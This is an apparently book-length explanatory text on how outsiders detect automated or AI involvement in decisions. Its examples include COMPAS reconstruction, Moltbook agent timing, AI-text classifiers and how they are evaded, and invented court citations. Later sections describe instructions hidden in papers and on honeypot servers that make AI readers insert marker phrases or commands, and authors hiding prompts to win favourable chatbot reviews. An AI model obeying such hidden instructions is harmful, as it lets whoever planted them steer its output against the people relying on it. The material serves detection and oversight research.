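Sometimes outsiders already know that software makes the decision and want to know what it responds to. Amazon's product pages feature one seller's offer in a panel called the Buy Box, which accounted for 82% of sales at the time of the Amazon study. An algorithm chooses the seller. Amazon has disclosed some of the factors the algorithm uses, but not their weights.

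For each product with several sellers, Chen and colleagues tried to predict the winner from seven facts about each seller: two comparisons with the lowest price, three measures of customer ratings and feedback, whether Amazon handled delivery, and whether the seller was Amazon itself. Their random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, picked the right seller 75% to 85% of the time, even for products with many sellers. Always guessing the cheapest seller, or the one at the top of Amazon's list, was right 50% to 60% of the time.

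The trained model also shows how useful each fact was for the prediction. The two price comparisons account for 69% of the total, positive feedback for 10%, and being Amazon for another 10%. The researchers warn against concluding from this that Amazon favours itself, because Amazon's algorithm also uses facts they could not measure, such as sales volume. If Amazon scores well on those, their effect will appear in the model as an effect of being Amazon.

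The accuracy figure may also be too high. The researchers used cross-validation, repeatedly training the model on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. This is meant to prevent a model from scoring well by memorising its examples. But a product's sellers and prices are often the same at 2:00 and at 2:25, so if one of those snapshots went into the training data and the other into the test data, the model was in effect tested on an example from its training data.

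Human decisions can be predictable, because people have habits and follow policies. Somebody who studied a bank manager's loan decisions for a year might predict 80% of them. Predictability is evidence of automation only if the predictions are close to perfect and extend to details that a person would overlook, such as a cut-off that holds to the penny in thousands of cases.

#### The COMPAS score

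Many US courts use COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its vendor, equivant (formerly Northpointe), does not publish the full formula. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to recover part of it from public records in Broward County, Florida, which contain people's scores, ages and criminal histories.

They first plotted scores against age. The lowest score at each age formed a smooth curve, and people with little or no criminal record lay on or near it. They took this curve to be the part of the score that depends on age alone, subtracted it from everyone's score, and looked at what could explain the remainder.

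COMPAS scores did not vary with age in a straight line, although the vendor's documentation implied that they would. ProPublica's 2016 analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age and reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that once they removed the curved age effect, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. Both analyses started from the same public data, so a wrong assumption about the effect of age was enough to change the conclusion about race.

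The reconstruction was only partial. The 2018 draft of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* includes a table of people with long criminal histories but low scores for violence. A clerk may have entered their histories wrongly, or the formula may give some offences less weight than one would expect, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the researchers answered a critical commentary by two Northpointe representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza. The company, under the name equivant, had already addressed COMPAS's inputs in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study that had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. According to equivant, the risk score has six, and most of the other items measure a person's needs and play no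 part in predicting reoffending.

If that is right, anyone who tried to work out the formula from the questionnaire would have gone badly wrong. Working from the results avoids that mistake, since an answer that has no effect on the score will show no effect in the data. But equivant also objects that the other study probably built and tested its own simple alternative to COMPAS on the same data, and a reconstruction from results can have the same problem. A flexible curve will usually fit the records it was drawn from, so the reconstruction would be more convincing if the same curve also appeared in another county's scores.

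Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only the score, not the court's decision. The judge sees the score along with everything else in the case, and a low score does not require anyone to release a defendant.

### Posting intervals on Moltbook

The timing of a scheduled program's actions can also reveal that it is a program. In 2026 several research groups tested this idea on Moltbook, a social network that opened that January for AI agents, programs built on large language models that can act by themselves. People soon shared screenshots of agents that claimed to be conscious or founded a religion. But an agent's owner can tell it what to post, so outsiders wanted to know which accounts ran by themselves and which had a person behind them. Detecting hidden AI involvement in a decision is a similar problem, although on Moltbook the hidden participant was the human.

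Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the fact that most agents start on a timer, check the site and then stop until the next run. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in whenever they like should make those intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts at random moments scores about 1 over a long period.

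Li applied this to the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. He classed the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% above 1 as influenced by people, and the remaining 29.9% as ambiguous. The method could not classify the 82% of all accounts that had posted fewer than five times.

Five posts give only four intervals, which is very few for this purpose. An account that posts five times at random moments has a 13% to 20% chance of scoring below 0.5, depending on which version of the standard deviation is used. The chance falls quickly as an account posts more, but some of the 15.3% could be accounts with no schedule.

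Errors in the other direction may be larger. Moltbook went offline for about two days after a security breach. An agent that posts every four hours without fail might have a record of ten four-hour intervals and one 48-hour interval across the shutdown. Its coefficient of variation would be 1.6, well inside the range that Li attributes to human influence. Unless the calculation excludes the shutdown, it could misclassify the most regular accounts on the site as human-influenced.

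Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or steered by people, so he used the shutdown as a check. All agents had to log in again afterwards, and the two kinds of account should have come back at different times. His paper gives two incompatible versions of what happened. In one, accounts steered by people returned first because autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to notice, and 87.7% of accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. In the other, autonomous agents returned first because they needed no reconfiguration, and their share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. The check doesn't confirm the method, because either order would have counted in its favor. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, since Li puts it at 44 hours but gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart.

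Li also tested whether irregular accounts differed in other ways that might indicate a person, such as promotional language or the owner's profile, and found that they did not. He concludes that each signal reflects a different aspect of human involvement, but the result would be the same if the timing had nothing to do with human involvement.

Other researchers have read irregular timing as a sign of automation. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of a 40-day period. By their measure, which counted comments as well as posts, 99 of the 100 were irregular. Yet 26% of the intervals were shorter than one second, and one account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The coefficient was high because these accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by long silences, as software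 does when it processes a batch of jobs.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times in those 40 days. An agent that followed each new instruction could change its posting rhythm several times without its owner doing anything. The standard schedule is also in doubt, since Zerhoudi and colleagues give the agents' default timer as 30 minutes, while Li gives the minimum interval for Moltbook as four hours.

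Very short gaps between comments are better evidence than regular timing, but they show only that software sent the comments. *Autoreflection* (2026) follows one account, eudaemon_0, that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Of the gaps between its comments, 48% were shorter than five seconds, and some pairs of comments, each more than 500 characters long, arrived within milliseconds of each other, which is faster than anyone can type. Moltbook later suspended the account temporarily because it had failed a test meant to prove that it was an AI. The timing doesn't show whether the owner had told the agent what to argue.

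*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days and 175,036 agents, does not try to sort the accounts. The paper cannot determine whether an agent is autonomous or whether a person directs or operates it, because Moltbook does not verify this. Li suggests testing how well the timing method works with experiments in which the researchers know which agents humans have prompted.

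## Repeated wording and machine-written text

Nadia's refusal letter contains three paragraphs of prose, which the welfare charity can compare with 400 other refusals. Outsiders can look for four kinds of trace in a text: boilerplate, statistical patterns typical of language models, leftover chatbot phrases and invented facts. Most of these are evidence about how the letter was written, not how the decision was made. Many people who recognise a chatbot's style, or think they do, nevertheless take it as proof that a machine made the decision.

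### What each trace shows

Boilerplate is wording that many letters share. Suppose 310 of the charity's 400 refusals contain the same sentence about not meeting "the conditions of the scheme". The letters must have a common source, but it could be an ordinary template. Offices used standard paragraphs long before they had AI, and an officer who has spent an hour on a claim may still paste one in. Exact repetition is, if anything, slight evidence against a large language model, which usually varies its phrasing when it writes each letter from scratch.

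Language models use some words and constructions more often than people do. These are evidence of who drafted or edited a text, but that may not be who decided the case, as with Nadia's letter. Text without these signs doesn't rule out an AI decision either, because a model can score the claims while the office sends refusals using a template that a person wrote.

Leftover phrases appear when someone copies a chatbot's answer together with its remarks to the user, such as "Sure, here is your paragraph". Hardly anyone would type that into an official letter, so the likelihood ratio for AI use is very high, but these phrases are too rare for their absence to mean much. A leftover phrase also shows that whoever sent the letter did not read it properly, although they may have read the claim.

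Language models also invent details that fit the context, including quotations and court cases. Suppose the office gives a second home that Nadia does not own as its reason for refusing her. Either it relied on false information, or it added a false reason to a decision it had already made. Such an error bears more directly on the decision than any feature of style. But officers also mix up files and misremember cases, so a false detail does not by itself show that a machine was involved.

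### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

Stylistic evidence is much stronger for thousands of texts than for one. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) treats a collection as a mixture of human and AI text. If *a* is the share of AI text, each word's frequency in the collection should be (1 − *a*) times its frequency in human text plus *a* times its frequency in AI text. A researcher who knows the human and AI frequencies can estimate *a* without deciding which texts came from a model.

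Suppose the word "comprehensive" appears in 4% of the letters that Nadia's benefits office sent before language models were on the market. A researcher gives a model the facts of the same cases, asks it for refusal letters, and finds the word in 44% of them. This year it appears in 14% of the office's letters. Then

0.14 = (1 − *a*) × 0.04 + *a* × 0.44

and *a* is 0.10 divided by 0.40, or 25%.

The same figures leave a lot of doubt about any single letter. One that contains "comprehensive" has a 79% probability of being AI text, and one without it still has a 16% probability.

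Liang and colleagues used all non-technical adjectives instead of one word, and sentences instead of whole documents. They took peer reviews from before ChatGPT and had a language model write reviews under the same instructions. For each adjective, they calculated the share of sentences containing it in each set. They multiplied the probabilities of each adjective being present or absent to get the probability of a sentence, once as human text and once as AI text. After checking the method on mixtures with known AI shares, they searched for the value of *a* that made the new reviews most probable.

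"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that a model had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, a large AI conference, and 16.9% of those for another, EMNLP 2023. The adjective "meticulous" had become 34.7 times as likely to occur in a sentence of an ICLR review. The paper found no significant evidence of ChatGPT use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

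#### Newer estimates

A word's frequency in AI text is hard to estimate because it depends on the model and the prompt. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that two studies, both of which prompted models to get this frequency, reached estimates of 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024.

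Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to each marker word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. On that trend, the word "these" would have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. How much AI use this implies depends on the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word.

| AI-assisted abstracts that contain "these" | Implied share of AI-assisted abstracts |
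|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 50% | 100% |

The share is at least 25%, whatever the model or prompt. To bring this minimum closer to the true share, the researchers counted the texts that contained at least one of a large set of marker words. Almost every AI-assisted text should contain one, so the assumption in the first row becomes nearly true.

With this method, they estimate that 89% of biomedical papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. The figure is 68% for abstracts, and for random 255-word passages it is 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. The 89% includes every paper in which a model helped with any part of the writing, so people could still have written most of the sentences, and it should not be compared with Liang and colleagues' percentages of sentences.

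*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) uses papers whose authors declared using a model to measure how often marker words appear in AI-assisted text. In 2026 marker words were about 2.5 times as common as before in all astronomy papers, and about three times as common in the declared ones. Dividing the excess of 1.5 by the excess of 2 gives an estimated 75% of papers written with a model's help. This assumes that authors who declare using a model use marker words as often as those who use one without declaring it. A welfare charity could do the same with a few dozen letters that an office had admitted writing with AI.

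#### How the estimate goes wrong

All these calculations need a reliable figure for what people would have written without AI. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may imitate it, and a trend from 2018 to 2022 would not reflect that. An office may also change its own wording. If a new template raised the frequency of "comprehensive" in Nadia's example from 4% to 10%, and nobody used AI, the estimated share of AI-written letters would still be 15%.

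Differences between groups of writers cause similar problems. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares estimates from one pooled human baseline with those from a separate baseline for each country and field. It also tests both on publications from 2021, for which the correct estimate is close to zero.

Low estimates most need to be checked against text known to contain no AI writing. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), the mixture method estimated a 2.5% AI share for a set of United Nations press releases that contained no AI text. Its estimate for LinkedIn job postings after ChatGPT's launch was only about 3%, which would mean little if the estimate for older postings had not been lower.

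Lists of marker words also go out of date. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the frequency of words typical of AI text rises and falls as developers release new models. An investigator who searched this year's letters for the marker words of 2024 could conclude that an office had stopped using AI when it had only switched to a newer model.

### Classifying single documents

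To judge whether a single text is AI-generated, people use classifiers, models trained to estimate the probability that it is. In 2026, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, used a classifier to reject papers and published its figures.

NeurIPS (2026) has a position-paper track for papers that argue a point of view, and it required submissions to be substantially human-written. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial classifier that divides a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window whose probability of containing AI text exceeds 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. A paper can score 100% even if people wrote some of its sentences, because a flagged window can include human-written text. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored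 100%.

To locate the AI text more precisely, the organisers repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers that scored 100% fell to about 2%, and the share that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of this fall occurred because the classifier was less sensitive with shorter windows. Ten test papers written by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the default windows, but none did with 100-word windows. With 50-word windows, their average score was 62%. Many decision letters are shorter than one default window, so a classifier is likely to miss more AI text in them than in papers.

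The organisers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) with no appeal under normal circumstances:

- 77 had scored at least 90%.
- 79 had scored at least 80%, and their authors had either sent in several papers alone or had another paper rejected.
- 22 had scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had made no declaration.

The rule about other rejected papers adds less evidence than it seems to, because if Pangram misreads one author's style, it will probably misread all of that author's papers.

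NeurIPS asked for proof that another 123 submissions (12.7%), which scored between 80% and 90%, had followed the policy. Their authors had until 15 June 2026 to supply a version history showing the paper before and after the AI edits. NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many did so successfully, which would have been a useful, if imperfect, test of the threshold.

#### How often classifiers flag human writing

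As a control, NeurIPS ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or higher. This rules out only false positive rates above about 2%, because even at 2%, a sample of 159 would contain no false positives about 4% of the time. If all 969 submissions had been human-written, a 2% rate would have produced about 19 false accusations. The rate of below 0.1% that NeurIPS cites from internal and external audits would have produced about one at most. The control also used the default windows, while the organisers used the 100-word windows for their decisions.

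Larger tests support the lower rate, at least for text written without AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a later version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. A freely available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or 7.9%. If the charity ran 400 human-written letters through each detector, it could expect no false flags from Pangram and about 32 from the free one.

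Detectors vary even more on text by people writing in a second language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The highest rates are partly due to the detectors' default settings, which the researchers did not change. Human editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, although the writers and their ideas were the same. The study is a warning about free detectors, but it did not test Pangram, so it doesn't show how Pangram performs on such writing.

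#### Text that people and models wrote together

Most of the practical difficulty comes from text that a person wrote and a model then edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial classifier, flagged none of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini polished those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%.

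These flags were correct in one sense, since a model had chosen many of the words. But Pangram is only about 1.5 times as likely to flag text that a model wrote from scratch as text that a model polished (97% versus 64%). A Pangram flag on Nadia's letter would therefore be strong evidence that a language model had worked on the text, but very weak evidence about whether an officer had first written their own explanation.

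The NeurIPS organisers got a more reassuring result. They tried the permitted kinds of editing on passages from ten papers, and Pangram flagged none of the edits. With only ten passages, though, a kind of editing that Pangram flags a quarter of the time would go unflagged in about one test in 18. The two tests also used different models, versions of Pangram and thresholds, and Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that improved the prose, not just the grammar.

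Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Karr and colleagues link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary, which theologians use more. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Theologians may have been more likely than chemists to use AI to write.

Users of a classifier can also cause errors by loosening the criteria for what counts as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both commercial classifiers on essays from before ChatGPT, and few received an "AI" label. But counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI and accepting lower confidence raised its false positive rate about tenfold. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the tool's scope, so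 a score means little for a letter that an officer wrote in French and software translated into English.

Detection is easy to avoid. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises machine prose, the two commercial classifiers flagged fewer than 4% of them. An unflagged letter is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it if the office has a reason to hide its use of AI.

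For its 2026 conference, ICLR used detection tools only to choose which papers and reviews its senior reviewers should check, and acted only when one of them found concrete evidence, such as invented references. This protects authors whose work is wrongly flagged, but it misses AI text that contains no visible mistakes.

### Canadian visa refusals

Applicants for Canadian visas have often argued that refusals with nearly identical wording must have come from software. They have mainly suspected Chinook, a tool that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses to show officers applicants' information. But if officers choose their reasons from a stock list, their letters will repeat sentences whether or not they have read the files.

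IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, denies that Chinook uses AI or recommends decisions. It says that trained officers make every refusal and that no automated tool can refuse an application or recommend refusing one. IRCC does use machine-learning models to sort visa applications and to approve the eligibility part of straightforward ones, and officers assess the rest. If this is accurate, AI affects refusals mainly by determining which applications reach an officer, and the wording of a refusal does not show this.

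Courts have not needed to resolve the question. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant argued that Chinook had produced the refusal. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that AI had helped to assemble the material, although IRCC denies that Chinook uses AI, but held that the court had to ask whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was used. An applicant can therefore win by showing that the reasons do not fit the file, but not just by proving that a machine was involved.

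IRCC gave reasons that did not fit the file when it refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. According to Powell's (2026) newspaper advice column, the department refused her application in February 2026 because her job duties supposedly did not match the experience she had claimed. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the duties the department attributed to her, which included "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels. The department later reopened her file.

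According to the Toronto Star, as quoted by Slashdot, Adé's refusal came with a disclaimer stating that generative AI had supported the processing, that an officer had verified everything it produced, and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. The disclaimer does not identify which sentences the AI produced, and an officer could have made the same mistake by pasting in details from an electrician's file. Either way, the refusal was based on duties that nobody had properly checked against Adé's application.

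In the same month, the briefing note stated that IRCC does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". It also listed generative AI among the department's tools "for creating summaries". IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* classifies summaries and producing documents as administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. Under that classification, all of IRCC's statements could be true even if an officer refused Adé because of an error in an AI summary.

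Outsiders now have more text to examine. According to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*, IRCC has sent the officer's decision notes with most refusals of temporary residence since July 2025, and of permanent residence since May 2026. A lawyer with several hundred notes could use the mixture method to estimate the share of AI-written text in them, if enough notes from before 2022 were available for comparison. The lawyer could also check the notes for job duties or family members that do not match the applicants' files.

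### Invented quotations in court decisions

Court decisions are easier to check for invented facts than visa refusals, because anyone can look up the cases a judge cites. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors of this kind. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit that included quotations not found in the cited cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools. The order quoted words that were not in the law and named parties who were not in the case.

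Neither judge explained the errors publicly at first. Senator Chuck Grassley asked both whether AI was responsible, and in October 2025 he published their replies. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks.

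Lawyers had shown from the text alone that the quotations were false. The admissions in the replies then established where the errors came from, information that outsiders usually lack. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, so a machine's part in the wording need not determine the outcome.

The same kind of error can have a different explanation. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports on a man whose refugee status a Canadian tribunal revoked in 2024. The central question was whether criminal harassment counts as a serious crime, and the tribunal's decision quoted a Federal Court ruling on that point. In November 2026 Judge Angus Grant found that no such ruling existed and sent the case back, adding that it was "completely unclear" how the citation had arisen. The man's own lawyer, who had good reason to look for AI use, told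 Mach that he did not think a tool was involved. He thought the tribunal had misunderstood the large volume of case law it received. The tribunal's parent body, the Immigration and Refugee Board, tells its members not to use AI to write decisions, but that policy does not prove that this member complied.

Ordinary citation errors are even weaker evidence, because a wrong year or page number can be a typing error, whereas someone or something has to make up a quotation that does not exist. *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* (Mach, 2026) describes an audit of the court's rulings, which the Chief Justice has promised to review.

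In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited fake cases (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). The province's courts issued guidelines in September (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*). According to Lee, judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, decide a case or draft the reasons. If a judge wrote every argument and then had a model rephrase the whole ruling, a classifier might flag every page even though the judge had followed the rules.

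## Planted markers that reveal a machine reader

A lawyer who studies the wording of a refusal has to estimate how often a person would write the same words without AI. Someone who supplies a document for the decision can avoid that problem by including a request for a response that hardly anyone would give by chance. Suppose Nadia attaches a statement to her housing claim and adds a line in white type on the white page, asking any language model that reads it to use the word "saffron" in its answer. An officer probably wouldn't notice the line, so if the refusal mentions saffron, a language model has almost certainly read her statement.

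A line like this is a planted marker, meaning content that a human reader would not see but a machine reader is likely to act on. It is stronger evidence than style because Nadia chose the word herself. The error rates of style-based detection depend on how people write without AI, which varies between writers and over time. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by choosing the marker at random.

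If Nadia draws "saffron" at random from a list of 10,000 words, and an officer's letter contains five words from that list, the chance that hers is among them is five in 10,000. The officer's writing style doesn't change this, because the draw is random.

### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The largest published use of planted markers comes from ICML, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 submissions in 2026. Many of its reviewers were authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. ICML offered two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

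Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers enforced it.

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to someone reading the page, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases usually came with it.
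4. The organisers searched each review for its paper's two phrases. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing in return for submitting papers, and ICML rejected their 497 submissions, about 2% of the conference's total.

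#### The chance of a coincidence

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains 170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 14.4 billion. A human-written review that contains exactly two of the phrases has a one in 14.4 billion chance of containing the right pair. Longer reviews contain more phrases, and eight phrases make 28 pairs, which raises the chance to about one in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban contained eight phrases, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 10,000, the figure the chairs published.

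If each review contained eight of the possible phrases, checking for a single planted phrase would have matched about 2.5 reviews by chance (53,000 × 8 ÷ 170,000), and ICML might have rejected the papers of two or three innocent reviewers.

For reviewers who paste in a chatbot's answer, the likelihood ratio is about 400 million (80% divided by 28 in 14.4 billion). Even if only one review in a million came from such a reviewer, a match would put the odds at about 400 to 1 that this review did. The base rate therefore hardly matters here, though it mattered a lot when the evidence was a stock phrase.

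These figures account only for chance matches. A human reviewer who found the hidden line and copied the phrases as a joke would also produce a match. If one human reviewer in 50,000 did this and got past the manual check, the likelihood ratio would fall to 40,000. That is still very strong evidence, but the error rate would then depend on rare human behaviour rather than the size of the dictionary.

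Like other evidence about wording, a match doesn't show that a model made the judgement. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the reviewer used a language model at some point while composing the review.

#### Checking thousands of reviews at once

ICML based its method on work by Rao and colleagues, whose senior author, Nihar Shah, was the conference's scientific integrity chair. Rao and colleagues wanted to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of falsely accusing even one person. The standard way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance by the number of tests. If the organisers accept a 5% chance of any false accusation and check 10,000 reviews, each accusation needs evidence that would have less than a 0.000005 chance (0.05 ÷ 10,000) of appearing if the reviewer were innocent.

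Rao and colleagues tried several markers, including an invented citation made from one of 9,999 surnames and one of 11 years. That gives 109,989 possible citations, so the chance of a coincidence in one review is at least 1 ÷ 109,989, or about 0.000009. This is above the limit, so under the correction the organisers could never accuse anyone.

Rao and colleagues instead limit the chance of any false match across all the reviews together. Before looking up which marker belongs to which paper, the organisers count every appearance of any possible marker in any review. Each appearance has a one in 109,989 chance of being the marker for that paper. If there are *T* appearances, the chance of at least one false match is at most *T* ÷ 109,989, which is below 5% if *T* is at most 5,499. Hardly any human review would open with one of these citations, so *T* should be far lower. When *T* is within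 the limit, the organisers can act on every match. If it is too high, they set aside the reviews with the most appearances, or the most common markers, until *T* is within the limit.

In tests, chatbots from early 2025 included the invented citation in 98.6% of reviews when the researchers hid the instruction in white text. When another model paraphrased the review, the marker survived more than 94% of the time. The detection method produced no false positives on more than ten thousand reviews.

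#### Why 795 is a minimum

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, and the marker was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Kim, Deng and colleagues (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026) later surveyed the conference's reviewers anonymously, leaving out those ICML had caught, and found that the method had missed many others. Among reviewers who had worked under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway, while the phrases had appeared in only 1.5% of the reviews.

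Models that failed to follow the instruction account for little of this gap. If they failed 20% of the time, the true number of pasted reviews would be about 994 (1.9%) instead of 795. Most of the people who admitted using a model must have used it in ways that left no phrases behind, such as asking it to explain the paper or rewriting its answer in their own words. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one counts reviewers and the other reviews, and only 1,486 people, including some who were not reviewers, completed the voluntary survey. But the commercial classifier Pangram also pointed to much wider use. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, it labelled only about half as human-written.

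The absence of a marker is weak evidence against AI use. If about one in 15 AI-assisted reviews contains the planted phrases, a review without them still has about 93% of its original odds of being AI-assisted.

The organisers also ran the search on about 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy and found the phrases in 2.9%, nearly twice the rate under the ban. They took no action on these reviews. ICML had moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the permissive policy to the ban, which made almost no difference to outcomes. It accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of those that stayed, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32. An outsider who saw only the decisions could not have told which papers had come under the ban.

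### Objections to covert prompts

The organisers of NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, who were not allowed to upload papers to chatbots. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), several reviewers objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on.

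Auer also sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed that the paper's authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but withdrew the rejection after he found hidden instructions in a second paper and read about them on Reddit. His mistake was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that ICLR now classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. A reviewer who finds such text can't tell from the page who added it. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who wrote in not to penalise the papers, but that doesn't help authors whose reviewers didn't ask.

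People who use screen-reading software face a related problem, since the software may read the hidden line aloud.

The Transmitter gives "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper" as examples of marker phrases from NeurIPS, and a human reviewer could easily write either. Ordinary phrases are safe if the organisers draw them at random from a large list for each paper. But Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said she had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, the error rate would depend on how often people write them, and random drawing is meant to avoid having to estimate that. If one human reviewer in 200 used both phrases, 20,000 human-written reviews would produce 100 false matches. The committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the prompts in detail without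 making them less effective, so outsiders can't check whether the phrases varied between papers.

Atito also argues that hidden prompts will not solve the bigger problems of peer review, and that reviewers get too much of the blame. Shah, who shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team, says researchers expressed "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviewers pasting in chatbot answers. His account and the complaints on social media come from people who chose to speak up, so neither shows what most reviewers think.

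### Palisade Research's decoy servers

Hidden instructions can also expose AI systems that act on a computer instead of writing a review. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a Palisade Research project, Reworr and Volkov (2025) set up decoy servers with deliberate security weaknesses and waited for hackers. They hid instructions in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some files. One instruction asked any language model to enter a meaningless command before doing anything else.

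The researchers had to distinguish three kinds of attacker, and neither the marker nor timing could do this alone.

| Attacker | Follows the hidden instruction | Usually answers within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack script | No | Yes |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | Often | Yes |

An ordinary script cannot understand an instruction written in English, but a person can read it and play along. A fast reply rules out a person, who needs several seconds to read and type. The researchers based their 1.7-second threshold on tests with their own agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the attack scripts that reached the servers were just as fast, so timing alone would have flagged them too. A quick job rejection can likewise come from a fixed rule.

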